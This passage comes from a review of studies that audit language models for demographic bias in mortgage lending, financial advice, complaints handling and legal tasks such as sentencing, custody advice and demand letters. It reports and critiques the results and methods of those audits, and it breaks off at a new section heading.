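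Both teams anticipated this objection. Bowen and colleagues regard mortgages as a test bed. Strict laws govern mortgage lending, and the models' training data probably included them, so a gap here suggests that gaps could also appear in customer service or investment advice, where models often receive names and addresses. Cook and Kazinnik call their test a worst case and add that even a model's summary or risk flag could bias the person making the decision.

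The replies justify testing these other uses, but they don't show that the same gaps exist there. In both studies, the gaps were smaller when a name, city or university replaced the racial label, so the headline figures probably overstate the gaps those models would have produced with an ordinary file. This may not hold for every model or proxy, since *Hidden in the Reasons* found large gaps in denials when only the neighbourhood changed.

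Mortgage assistants already in use mostly check documents. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026), partly funded by the vendor Tidalwave, collected questions that users had asked one such assistant, such as whether payroll deposits matched the stated employer. The researchers then added deposits to invented bank statements, changing only the sender's name, and asked seven models which deposits could have come from abroad. The models flagged 15.7% of deposits from senders with English names and 74.0% of those from senders with non-English names. An applicant whose relatives have Chinese or Arabic names could therefore face extra questions before anyone assesses the loan. The gap narrowed from 58 to 33 percentage points when the researchers kept only the answers in which the models rated their confidence highest.

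## What do approval rates hide?

Approval rates don't show the reasons a model gives for denials, which can differ between groups even when their approval rates are nearly equal. They also leave out other text a lender may use a model to write, such as rejection letters, replies to complaints and financial guidance. Few researchers have audited this text, and most of their work dates from 2026.

The reason for a denial matters because applicants need it to know what to fix. Someone denied for having too much debt can pay some off and apply again, and someone denied because the lender used the wrong income figure can dispute it. An applicant whose only stated reason is "Other" doesn't know what to fix or dispute. US lenders must state the principal reasons for a denial. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that if those reasons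 didn't have to be the real ones, a lender could hide discrimination by giving an innocuous reason.

### More reasons for the same denial

In November 2026, Nishtha Agarwal and colleagues at the University of Washington audited both decisions and reasons in *Hidden in the Reasons*. They took real mortgage applications from 2023 that lenders in five states had denied, all from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They made a copy of each application that placed it in a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. The copy changed only the neighbourhood's relative income and the percentage of its residents who belonged to a minority.

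Four small open models judged both versions of 8,373 applications under four different instructions, for a total of 267,936 evaluations. A model that denied an application also had to choose from the nine standard reasons that lenders use when they report denials to the government.

The researchers compared the two versions separately for each state and minority group, which gave 15 comparisons per model. The table shows the results without any instruction about fairness:

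| Model | Average extra denials in minority neighbourhoods, in points | Comparisons with significantly more denials | Comparisons with significantly more reasons per denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Llama Open Finance 8B | 8.8 | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 11 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

The largest gap in denials was 20.6 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and 34.0% of the same applications when the neighbourhood was mostly White.

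Mistral 7B would have passed an audit of its decisions in most places. But when it denied both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the one from the minority neighbourhood. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons, compared with 2.56 for the White versions, and it cited "Other" in 51.3% of denials, compared with 7.7%. Mistral denied only about a fifth of the 373 applications in that group, so those figures come from at most 78 applications. But "Other" was also significantly more common in ten of the other 14 comparisons.

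Some of the extra reasons had no basis in the application. Llama Open Finance 8B, a version of Llama trained further on financial material, cited credit history in 52.6% of its denials for Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 45.9% of those for the matching White ones. The prompt contained no credit history, so the model was inventing credit problems for both groups. Llama 3.1 8B cited collateral (the value of the home that secures the loan) more often for Black neighbourhoods, even though the loan-to-value ratio was identical.

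The models don't seem to have simply copied human lenders, because their reasons overlapped little with those the real lenders gave for the same applications. The overlap was usually slightly smaller for the minority version of an application. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study of real denials. Like the models, the lenders in that study gave "Other" as a reason more often to applicants of colour than to comparable White applicants, but they cited collateral less often.

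The prompt stated the neighbourhood's minority share, so the audit shows how these models respond when they are told who lives in an area, but not whether they would infer it from an address. The prompt also left out the credit score and savings, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood. Lenders had denied all the applications, and Bowen and colleagues had found GPT-4 Turbo's largest gaps among weaker applicants. The gaps could be smaller for a typical applicant with a complete file, or in the larger commercial models that the researchers didn't test.

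### Fairness instructions and vaguer reasons

A simple instruction to "use no bias" had closed GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap in the earlier mortgage audit. Agarwal and colleagues tried three longer instructions, with much less success. The table shows the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points:

| Instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Open Finance 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
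| No fairness instruction | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Obey fair lending law | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Ignore the neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as a fair lending examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood worked best, and more than halved the gap in Llama 3.1 8B. But in 10 of the 15 comparisons, the same instruction made that model cite credit history against applications from minority neighbourhoods significantly more often, a difference that was absent without the instruction.

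Two of the instructions also made the reasons vaguer. Without any instruction, "Other" was significantly more common for minority neighbourhoods in 20 of the 60 comparisons across the four models. That number rose to 35 when the prompt told the models to obey fair lending law and to 29 when it told them to act as an examiner, but fell to 15 when it told them to ignore the neighbourhood. In Qwen2.5 7B, the instruction to obey the law replaced specific reasons with the vague one. With that instruction, the model gave fewer reasons for Black neighbourhoods in Illinois than for the White versions (4.39 against 5.21), which an auditor who only counted reasons would have taken as a sign that the instruction had helped. But it cited "Other" in 68.1% of denials for the Black neighbourhoods, compared with 41.7%.

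These results may not apply to a well-built system. The researchers sent every prompt in a single format, different from the one the developers had used in training, and this mismatch can change how closely a model follows its instructions.

### Equal decisions, different internals

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (May 2026), Jagdish Tripathy and Marcus Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England but wrote in their own names, looked for bias inside a model whose decisions were fair. They invented 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name, and had Google's Gemma 3 12B answer "A" to approve or "B" to deny.

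The model approved 27.27% of the White-named applications and 27.13% of the Black-named ones. Its decision changed in 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the White name and 10 in favour of the Black name. This is good evidence of equal decisions on this task. The 90% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.4 to 0.6 percentage points, so the model would pass an equivalence test with a margin of one percentage point.

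The researchers then examined the model's hidden states. A language model processes a prompt in stages called layers, and Gemma 3 12B has 48 of them. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. The last layer's numbers determine the answer, which is all that an ordinary audit examines.

For each pair, Tripathy and Buckmann took the hidden state just before the model answered, subtracted the White-named version from the Black-named one, and averaged the differences over all pairs. If the names had no consistent effect inside the model, this average would be close to zero. Its length grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. But the hidden states grew too, and the average difference was about 1% of their size both in the middle of the model and near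 the end.

To test whether this difference could affect decisions, the researchers used steering (altering the hidden states partway through the calculation), as Cook and Kazinnik had done to reduce bias. For 32 White-named applications that the model had approved, they added a multiple of the average difference to the hidden states, pushing them towards those of Black-named applications. When they added 40 times the difference in certain middle layers, almost all the approvals became denials. Steering was much less effective in the other combinations they tried, such as pushing denied Black-named applications towards the White-named group.

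Multiplying a 1% difference by 40 changes the hidden state by about 40%, far more than any name does. As a check, the researchers repeated the test with the average difference between names of the same race, which had much less effect. But that difference was also much smaller, so multiplying it by 40 produced a smaller change. An equally large change in a direction unrelated to race would have been a better comparison.

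Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B also made equal decisions while their hidden states differed by race. But steering Qwen mainly changed its decisions on applications with Black-associated names, and steering Llama made its output incoherent. The researchers also found that certain prompts, or a small amount of retraining, could make Gemma's decisions biased.

### Does a hidden signal harm anyone?

One could reasonably object that a signal harms nobody if it doesn't affect a model's normal answers. Applicants see only the model's decisions, and a lender has no reason to add numbers to its calculations. Any model that can read names will represent them differently, and Tripathy and Buckmann acknowledge that this information may have legitimate uses in other tasks.

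The objection is convincing for the exact configuration that passed the audit, but less so once the lender rewrites the prompt or retrains the model. The researchers cite earlier work in which retraining a model for an unrelated purpose accidentally weakened its safeguards. In their own tests, they deliberately tried to create bias through prompts and retraining, so the results show that bias can return, but not how often it would return by accident. One precaution is to repeat the ordinary audit after every change, since it measures what applicants would actually experience.

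The test also allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer, so it couldn't show whether the names would have affected the model's reasons. Mistral's results show that reasons can differ even when decisions are the same.

### Rejection letters

Nobody appears to have published an audit of real lenders' rejection letters. The closest study is by Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. They had a conventional statistical model make decisions about loans, jobs and education without seeing protected traits such as sex, then asked five language models to explain the unfavourable decisions to the people concerned. The loan cases were 100 applicants from German loan records from the 1970s.

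Each prompt included the person's details and the three factors that most influenced the decision. One explanation was that the applicant's requested 48-month loan was much longer than the average of about 18 months for approved applicants. The researchers generated the explanations with the person's protected traits stated, left out or swapped, to find out what caused any differences.

They found significant differences between groups in all four datasets. Certain details in the file tended to trigger plausible but false statements in some explanations. Those details were more common in some groups, so leaving out the protected traits didn't solve this problem, though using a more accurate language model did. When the prompt stated the traits, the models also gave less explanation to some groups, or described their cases more negatively. These were groups that have historically faced discrimination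 or that stereotypes associate with worse results. Leaving out the traits mostly removed this second difference. A lender can easily leave them out, since a letter about the length of a loan doesn't need to depend on the applicant's sex, but the lender would still have to check the letter's facts.

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) reports differences in the length, tone and complexity of explanations from five models, including explanations of credit decisions. This is much weaker evidence, because the main analysis ignored the direction of each difference and tested only whether the typical difference was above zero. If a model wrote ten more words for the Black name in half the pairs and ten more for the White name in the other half, the average difference would be ten words, even though neither group got longer explanations overall. Almost any two texts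 that aren't identical would produce a positive result on this test.

### Complaints and debt collection

Customers also write to lenders, and how they write can reveal their age, education or class. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested whether writing style affects the remedy customers get. He took 1,000 real complaints about US financial companies and had two language models rewrite each one in 36 styles, such as that of an older, college-educated city dweller. GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and a decision model called Jev then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money.

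The models treated the groups almost equally on average. Styles associated with older, better-educated and wealthier people did slightly better, but the share who received money never differed by more than half a percentage point between groups. But two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, depending on the model. GPT-5 mini awarded money in only 11.4% of cases, yet for 22.9% of complaints its decision depended on which of the 36 versions it read.

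Some rewrites had accidentally changed a relevant fact. Two other models checked a sample of the rewrites and flagged 3.3% and 11.7% of them, but most of the inconsistency remained when Priest excluded the flagged versions. He also tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This nearly eliminated GPT-4o mini's gaps by education and class, but it reversed two of Jev's gaps and didn't make either model's decisions on individual complaints clearly more consistent.

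No audit of debt collection messages seems to exist. The closest is a test of a tool that helps courts review default judgments, which are rulings against people who never responded to a lawsuit. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), researchers changed the defendants' names in 155 cases brought by companies that buy unpaid debts. The tool's accuracy was equivalent across racial groups and sexes within a margin of 2 percentage points. The researchers think this is partly because the tool checks specific facts and must quote the documents. A message that asks someone to pay leaves much more room for differences in tone, so this result is weak evidence about debt collection.

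### Financial advice

Financial advice has received more attention, mostly for gender bias. In *Implicit bias in LLMs*, Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav (2024) sent GPT-4 a set of 2,400 prompts that mentioned the customer's profession but not their sex. People in stereotypically female professions were advised to take less risk, in simpler and more patronising language, according to a summary by Etgar and Oestreicher-Singer, *Is Chat-GPT's Financial Advice (Unintentionally) Gender Biased?* Profession is also related to income, so part of the difference in risk may have been justified.

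Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a "Wo"*, avoided this problem by changing only the word "man" to "woman". Across 33 models from five companies, the models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less of their money into equity funds, which invest in company shares. The gap persisted in newer models but shrank when the prompt said more about the investor. On savings of $100,000, it means $1,800 less in shares, which would cost about $72 in a year when shares earned 4 percentage points more than the alternative. That is small for any one person, but the losses would add up over a lifetime of saving.

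Mahajan (2026) found a much larger gap in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, a collection of 31,734 GPT-4o responses to invented Indian customers. The prompts didn't include how much money the customers had, so GPT-4o had to guess. On average, it assumed that men had 60.1% more than otherwise identical women. A few very high guesses account for much of this gap, since the difference in medians was only 8%. GPT-4o also assumed that customers from disadvantaged castes had less money.

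The gender gap was 60.1% without the customer's district and 2.5% with it, and Mahajan attributes the drop to the geographic information. But the customers with a stated district appear to have all been young adults, while the others ranged up to age 70, where the gap was especially large. Age could therefore explain much of the drop.

Human advisers are not an unbiased baseline either. *Gender differences in financial advice* examined about 27,000 real meetings and found that advisers recommended more expensive funds to women than to men.

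The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has tested whether guidance from language models helps customers, but has not published results by group. *Money Talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025) describes two FCA pilots with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first, the models wrote simple definitions of financial terms, which FCA staff mostly rated as accurate. In the second, 9,305 UK adults had to choose the best savings account for an imaginary customer. Of those who read ordinary questions and answers, 49% chose correctly. The share was 12 percentage points lower among those who had only a chatbot, which gave answers that a language model had written in advance. About a quarter of that group never opened the chatbot and so saw no guidance.

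According to the annexes to the FCA's *Money talks* (2025), the researchers recruited extra younger and older people to compare groups. But the published analysis uses age and gender only as statistical controls, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot was worse for older people or for women. Everyone also got the same fixed answers, so the pilot couldn't test whether a model gives different guidance to different customers. Ahmed and colleagues leave research on customers with particular access needs or vulnerabilities for future work. A separate FCA study, *A pilot study into bias in natural language processing*, measured gender and ethnicity bias in word embeddings (the lists of numbers that software uses to represent the meanings of words), not in advice to customers.

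## What has been tested in legal judgment, advice and drafting?

Most bias audits in law test a model in the role of a judge. Fewer test the advice that models give people without a lawyer. Audits of the letters, contracts and reports that models write are hard to find, although lawyers and courts mostly use models for documents.

The results look similar to those in medicine and lending. Models from 2024 often gave a different prison sentence when an irrelevant detail changed, but in a small test of newer models, changing only the person's name or race had little effect.

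### Sixty-five details that shouldn't affect a sentence

The broadest test is *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 1,100 Chinese criminal cases and listed 65 details that shouldn't normally affect the sentence. Some concern the defendant or the victim, such as sex, religion or savings, and others concern the proceedings, such as the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. The researchers wrote a sentence for each possible value of a detail, such as "Defendant is female", and added each one separately to every case. There were 161 values in total, which gives 177,100 versions. Sixteen models released between January 2024 and January 2025 then had to act as a judge and give a prison term in months.

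Hu and colleagues measured inconsistency, bias and imbalanced inaccuracy. Inconsistency is a kind of flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes when a detail changes. Bias is a consistent shift in one direction. To measure it, they compared versions of the same case and estimated how much each detail changed the logarithm of the sentence length, where an effect of 0.05 means a sentence about 5% longer. Imbalanced inaccuracy means that the model's sentences are further from the real judge's for one group than for another. If the judge gave both men and women 150 months, and a model gave men 100 and women 200, the model would be biased but equally inaccurate for both.

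The main results come from 15 models run at temperature 0. On average, changing a detail altered the answer in roughly 15% to 18% of cases. Fourteen of the 15 models showed significant bias, and 14 showed imbalanced inaccuracy.

The researchers reached these verdicts by counting the significant effects in each model and calculating how likely chance alone was to produce that many. Each of the 65 details has one reference value, which leaves 96 comparisons, so chance would produce about five significant effects at the 5% level. The same group built *JustEva* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit that lets users run this test on any model they connect, and used it to count 27 significant effects in GLM 4 and 30 each in Qwen2.5 72B and Gemini Flash 1.5. The comparisons aren't fully independent because they reuse the same cases, but that is unlikely to explain so large an excess.

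Where sex had a significant effect, the models generally gave women shorter sentences. Defendants with rural household registration tended to get longer sentences. Earlier research had found both patterns among human judges. The defendant's wealth affected the sentences given by most of the models, and the victim's age affected those given by only one.

These results don't show how large the effects are, because with 1,100 cases even a very small shift can be statistically significant. The inconsistency figure also includes each model's instability floor. Some of the details would look odd in a real file. Chinese judgments don't record the judge's sexual orientation or savings, so mentioning them might lead a model to treat them as relevant.

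The models' sentences were also inaccurate, differing from the real ones by an average of 65 months, or 219%. A sentence can't be more than 100% too short, so the models' sentences must often have been far too long. *AI and Racial Bias in Legal Decision-Making*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, describes a student project on US federal cases and raises a related worry that a model's sentence may be no better than a random number.

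The more accurate models showed more bias. Hu and colleagues think that models learn real judges' biases along with their sentencing habits. If so, accuracy against past judgments is a bad test of fairness, because a model that perfectly copied a biased court would get a perfect score. They also found fewer significant biases in the less consistent models, which is partly to be expected because noise makes real effects harder to detect. Newer models did no better than older ones, but all 16 were released within about a year of each other.

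### A stolen phone in Warsaw

Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka (2025), in *Bias or Justice?*, tested a much simpler case. They wrote an indictment in Polish for the theft of a smartphone from a shopping centre, and asked three open models for a verdict. In one experiment, they changed only the defendant's name and sex. The table shows the average prison sentence and suspended sentence in months, with the p-value for each difference:

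| Model | Prison, women | Prison, men | p-value | Suspended, women | Suspended, men | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 6.58 | 8.86 | 0.098 | 26.40 | 25.33 | 0.899 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.85 | 6.00 | 0.182 | 20.85 | 23.36 | 0.012 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.48 | 4.97 | 0.669 | 14.76 | 16.30 | 0.953 |

The paper's abstract reports significant gender bias, but only one of the six differences has a p-value below 0.05, and that one isn't significant after Holm's correction.

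The evidence on birthplace is stronger, and it shows foreign-born defendants receiving more lenient treatment. Gemma gave women born in Middle Eastern or African cities an average of 2.38 months, compared with 4.49 for women born in Warsaw. Llama gave men born abroad suspended sentences averaging 16.57 months, compared with 23.36 for men born in Warsaw. Struniawski and colleagues say the models may reflect real inequalities in sentencing, but the American research they cite found harsher treatment of Black and Hispanic defendants. The birthplace results for Mixtral are best ignored, because the published averages are almost identical to Llama's, which suggests a copying error.

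The spread within one group was much larger than any gap between groups. Mixtral's sentences for men ranged from 0 to 40 months, although the indictments differed only in the name.

### Newer models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, tested 11 models in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Changing the person's name or race changed 3.7% of decisions in criminal cases and 0.9% of assessments of whether a legal case had merit. Changing only punctuation or a single word changed about 5% of decisions. They conclude that training has largely dealt with this kind of bias.

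The conclusion is plausible, but the test was small. Each model answered only ten demographic pairs on criminal justice, so the 3.7% is an average over about 110 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4% to 9.1%. Some cases may also have been too easy. In one example, the model chooses between a diversion program, probation and prison for a first-time offender with a steady job who had two grams of marijuana, a decision few judges would find hard whatever the defendant's name.

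Basu and Chakraborty also wrote cases from real charges, ages and criminal records in data on COMPAS, a program some US courts have used to predict reoffending. GPT-5.2 changed its decision in 7.5% of 200 pairs. That is twice the rate in the invented cases, but the confidence interval runs from 4.6% to 12.0%, which includes the 5% baseline. The flip rate doesn't show which defendants did worse.

Swapping names can't detect every kind of unfairness to a party. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked people and 26 models to judge what was reasonable in 25 legal questions. The models mostly agreed with the people, but their answers were more favourable to the government and to corporations than the people's were. A model with this tendency could be too hard on a person in a dispute with a large company, and equally so whatever the person's name.

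### Helping a judge without deciding

*TriBench-Ko* (2026) tests 13 models in Korean on four tasks that support a judge's decision: summarising judgments, picking relevant precedents, identifying the legal issues, and matching evidence to claims. For each item, the model reads a document and decides whether a statement about it is right or wrong. The 1,414 items cover eight kinds of failure, including invented facts, omissions and demographic bias.

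To test for demographic bias, the researchers changed a person's sex, nationality or economic status in the document. A model passed only if it got both versions right. This mixes bias with ordinary error, because a model that gets both versions wrong fails even though it treated the two people alike. A.X 3.1 Light, for example, got the worst demographic bias score of the 13 models, even though it answered "yes" to everything and so couldn't have treated anyone differently.

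The researchers also published each model's average accuracy over the two versions, which makes it possible to separate the two problems. If a model is right about both versions in 80.8% of pairs but has an average accuracy of 85.2%, the missing 4.4 points come from pairs in which it got one version right. Each of those pairs adds only half a pair's worth of correct answers, so there must be 8.8% of them. The same calculation for six models gives:

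| Model | Right about both | Answer changed | Wrong about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.8% | 8.8% | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.7% | 9.8% | 10.5% |
| Phi-4 | 75.0% | 7.6% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 73.8% | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| KT Midm 2.0 | 65.1% | 7.0% | 27.9% |

GPT-5.4 has the best score. It changed its answer more often than Qwen3.5 9B but made fewer mistakes. A court that chose a model by the published score would therefore be selecting mostly for accuracy. When GPT-5.4 was given other items five times without any change, its answers agreed 99.5% of the time, so random variation probably explains little of its 8.8% rate of changed answers. Sensitivity to any rewording might explain more.

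Models did worst on items that changed a person's sex. The four best models overall answered 65% to 70% of these correctly, compared with 80% to 100% of the items that changed nationality. But only 28 source items test demographic bias, and the ones about sex may just have been harder.

### Advice for people without a lawyer

Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* that the number of people who file US federal civil cases without a lawyer has risen more than 50% above earlier averages since the release of ChatGPT. They took requests from 65 court cases about people who had received legal help from a non-lawyer, and put them to 23 chatbots. In 58.4% of 26,910 responses, the chatbot gave advice or did work that the law reserves for lawyers, such as drafting a court document. Newer chatbots did this more often.

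Four lawyers who read a sample of the conversations found that the chatbots often failed to ask for essential facts. Escher and colleagues varied whether the user named a location but not who the user was, so their audit can't show bias between groups. Such bias is still worth testing for, because a chatbot that doesn't ask for facts has to assume something, as GPT-4o did when it guessed how much money its Indian customers had.

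*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) tested whether a user's earlier messages affect the legal information they get. The researchers used 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people whose sex, age and ethnicity were on record. After each conversation they added the same yes-or-no questions, such as whether an employee may refuse to let an employer track their phone. They then measured how often the answers from Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B gave the user the stronger legal position.

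Llama gave women and non-binary people more favourable answers than men. Qwen favoured Black users over White ones, and White users over those of mixed ethnicity. Across all the groups, the two models tended to show opposite biases, so there is no general rule about who gets the better answer.

The effects look small, at around 0.1 in log odds or less, which would move a probability of 50% to about 52.5%. Kearney and colleagues had also picked the questions each model was least sure about, where small influences matter most. And these weren't counterfactual pairs. The groups may have talked about different subjects, some users may have stated their identity outright, and nearly all the Black users came from Africa. The test is closer to real use than a swapped name, but it can't show what caused the difference. (Writing style matters in criminal cases too, as later tests of dialect show.)

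### Adam, Eve and the children

In January 2026, a Czech team published a small study of custody advice, *Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026). They asked four models what share of the children's time each parent in a divorcing couple should have under Czech law. The parents were called Adam and Eve in one version and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other. Every prompt gave one parent one of nine problems, such as depression, heavy drinking, large secret debts or violence towards the children. The researchers ran each combination 20 times and got 2,494 usable responses out of 2,880.

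Adam and Eve can't be compared directly, because their situations differ. Eve took parental leave and earns less. The fair comparison is between Eve and Parent2, who has the same history, and between Adam and Parent1. The table shows the average share of time for the parent with the problem:

| Model | Adam | Parent1 | Eve | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4% | 32.8% | 35.4% | 31.8% |
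| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 31.7% | 48.9% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5% | 27.3% | 33.0% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7% | 38.5% | 40.7% | 41.6% |

The name Adam lowered the father's share by less than two points in every model. The name Eve raised the mother's share by about three points in Gemini, nearly four in GPT-5 nano and 14 in Claude. In Llama, Eve did slightly worse than the neutral baseline, although Harašta and colleagues write that she did better in all four models.

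Claude's result comes mostly from the cases with the worst behaviour. When Parent2 had repeatedly attacked the other parent, Claude gave them 30% of the parenting time, but when Eve had done it, she got 68%. For violence against the children, the shares were 3% and 67%. Eve's shares seem implausibly high and may reflect a recording error. Her 68% is close to the 70% that the other parent got in the neutral version, so if Claude sometimes listed the parents in the opposite order, the researchers' script could have recorded Adam's share as Eve's. The researchers generally didn't keep the full text of the answers, so the saved data may not show whether this happened.

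The study describes a single family, so running one prompt 20 times does not show whether the results hold for other families. Harašta and colleagues ran no significance tests and call their results preliminary. Their design is worth repeating with more families, because a parent may never ask for half of the parenting time if a chatbot predicts that a court will give them a third.

### Why a document is harder to audit

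A search of a large preprint archive found no audits of letters, pleadings, contracts or police reports that vary the identity of the person concerned. The search didn't cover asylum statements, legal memos or case summaries, so audits of those may well exist. Hu and colleagues mention one audit of summaries and criticise it for not using statistical tests. In that audit, Deroy and Maity looked in 2023 for bias by gender, race, country and religion in automated summaries of court judgments.

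Police reports are a worrying gap in testing because software for writing them already exists. In *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs*, Ibrahim, Fu and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for the police equipment company Axon, describe a system that drafts reports from imperfect speech transcripts. In *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), one contributor warns that a model summarising incident reports could amplify slight biases in an officer's wording. This is only a prediction, but the medical audits found something similar when a doctor's doubting phrase led models to recommend less treatment. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) did audit police dispatch, where the output is a decision.

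One reason for the gap is that documents are much harder to compare than decisions. An auditor can easily tell whether two loan decisions match, but two letters nearly always differ, even when the model writes both from the same prompt, so the auditor has to decide which differences matter. The letters may differ in tone, from apologetic to firm, or in whether the client asks for money or only an explanation. An omitted argument is especially easy to miss because the letter can read well without it, and a client who doesn't know the law won't notice either.

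### A demand letter for two tenants

Suppose a landlord has kept a tenant's $1,500 deposit without giving a reason. In this invented example, state law required the landlord to return the money within 30 days, and a landlord who keeps a deposit in bad faith also owes a penalty of twice the deposit. The tenant can therefore claim up to $4,500. An auditor asks a model to write a demand letter for Emily Walsh, then one for Lakisha Washington, with all other facts the same. The auditor scores each letter on the amount claimed, the statutes cited and the payment deadline.

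Emily's letter claims $4,500, cites the rules on both the deadline and the penalty, and gives the landlord 10 days. Lakisha's claims $1,500, cites only the rule on the deadline, and gives 14 days. This looks like strong evidence of bias, so the auditor has the model write ten letters for each tenant:

| | Emily Walsh | Lakisha Washington |
|---|---|---|
| **Letters claiming $4,500** | 7 | 4 |
| **Letters claiming $1,500** | 3 | 6 |
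| **Average claim** | $3,600 | $2,700 |
| **Average number of relevant statutes cited** | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| **Average deadline** | 11 days | 12 days |

Emily's ten letters form 45 pairs, and in 21 of them (7 × 3), or 47%, the two letters claim different amounts. Because letters for the same woman differ this often, the $3,000 difference in the first pair meant very little. The $900 gap between the averages is better evidence, but still weak. If the name had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 7 against 4 would occur about 37% of the time.

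More letters would show whether the model treats these two names differently in this one dispute. To show that race is the reason, the auditor would need several names for each group, as in the pain audit, and many different disputes.

The auditor should decide what a good letter contains, and which score matters most, before reading any letters. A larger claim is better only up to what the law allows, so demanding $10,000 for Emily would not help her. The shortest deadline isn't always best either, because a landlord may ignore a demand for payment by tomorrow.

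Counting statutes is the weakest of the three. In *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), researchers had seven open models decide legal questions and name the authority behind each decision. The models named the right one 67% to 100% of the time. But when the researchers replaced that authority with an unrelated one, the decision changed at most 22% of the time on one set of US case-law questions, and at most 50% on questions about contracts. A letter can cite the penalty rule and still not ask for the penalty, so the auditor should check whether each citation supports a demand.

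None of the three scores captures tone or missing arguments. People could rate the letters' tone with the names removed, so that the raters' own biases about names don't affect the ratings. For missing arguments, the auditor could list the points that any competent letter would make, such as the missed 30-day limit and the lack of any stated reason, and check each letter for them. Having a model do this would be cheaper, but the models in TriBench-Ko were worst at spotting omissions. They often accepted a summary that had the right conclusion but left out the court's reasons.

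### When the law asks for a different answer

A tenant's name has nothing to do with a deposit, so letters drafted for tenants who differ only in name should be equivalent. In other areas, the law makes personal circumstances relevant. An asylum claim can depend on the applicant's religion or nationality, so statements drafted for two applicants who differ only in nationality should describe different dangers.

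Hu and colleagues handled this by leaving out some cases. They didn't vary the defendant's job in bribery cases, for example, because taking a bribe as an official is a different offence. When they tested age, they left out defendants under 18 or over 75, since Chinese law treats them differently. This avoids mistaking legal differences for bias, but the test can't show whether a model handles the excluded cases fairly.

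Bias is harder to judge in custody cases. Czech law doesn't distinguish between mothers and fathers, but it does take into account who can meet the child's needs, and the parent who took parental leave may have a stronger case. In practice, Czech courts gave sole custody to the mother in 64.5% of cases in 2024, down from 86.6% in 2012. If a father asks what a court is likely to do, an accurate answer may have to reflect that, but his sex shouldn't matter if he asks what he is entitled to request. Unless an auditor makes clear which question the model is answering, they can't tell whether a difference between answers to mothers and fathers is bias or a fair forecast. Even a fair forecast can do harm if it persuades fathers not to seek custody.

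An auditor can test whether a mitigating fact, one that justifies a lighter sentence, counts equally for everyone. Suppose a model gives a man and a woman 24 months each for the same offence. The auditor then adds to both files that the defendant is the only carer for two small children, and the woman's sentence falls to 18 months and the man's to 22. Reducing both sentences was correct, but there is no legal reason to take six months off hers and only two off his. An audit of the original files would have found no bias.

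The Czech study came close to this design, since it gave the same nine problems to a mother and a father. But every version included one of the problems, so the study had no baseline for measuring how much time each parent lost because of it.

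## Does the design of the test decide the result?

Audits of similar tasks have reached opposite results in medicine, lending and law, partly because researchers design the tests differently. An auditor chooses which cue signals a person's group, whether the model sees one case at a time or several side by side, and how obvious to make the comparison. These choices can change the size of the gap between groups and even which group it favours. But they don't explain every result. The penalty for writing in African American English, for example, is large and appeared in all 19 models that one researcher tested in early 2026.

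### Four ways to signal the same group

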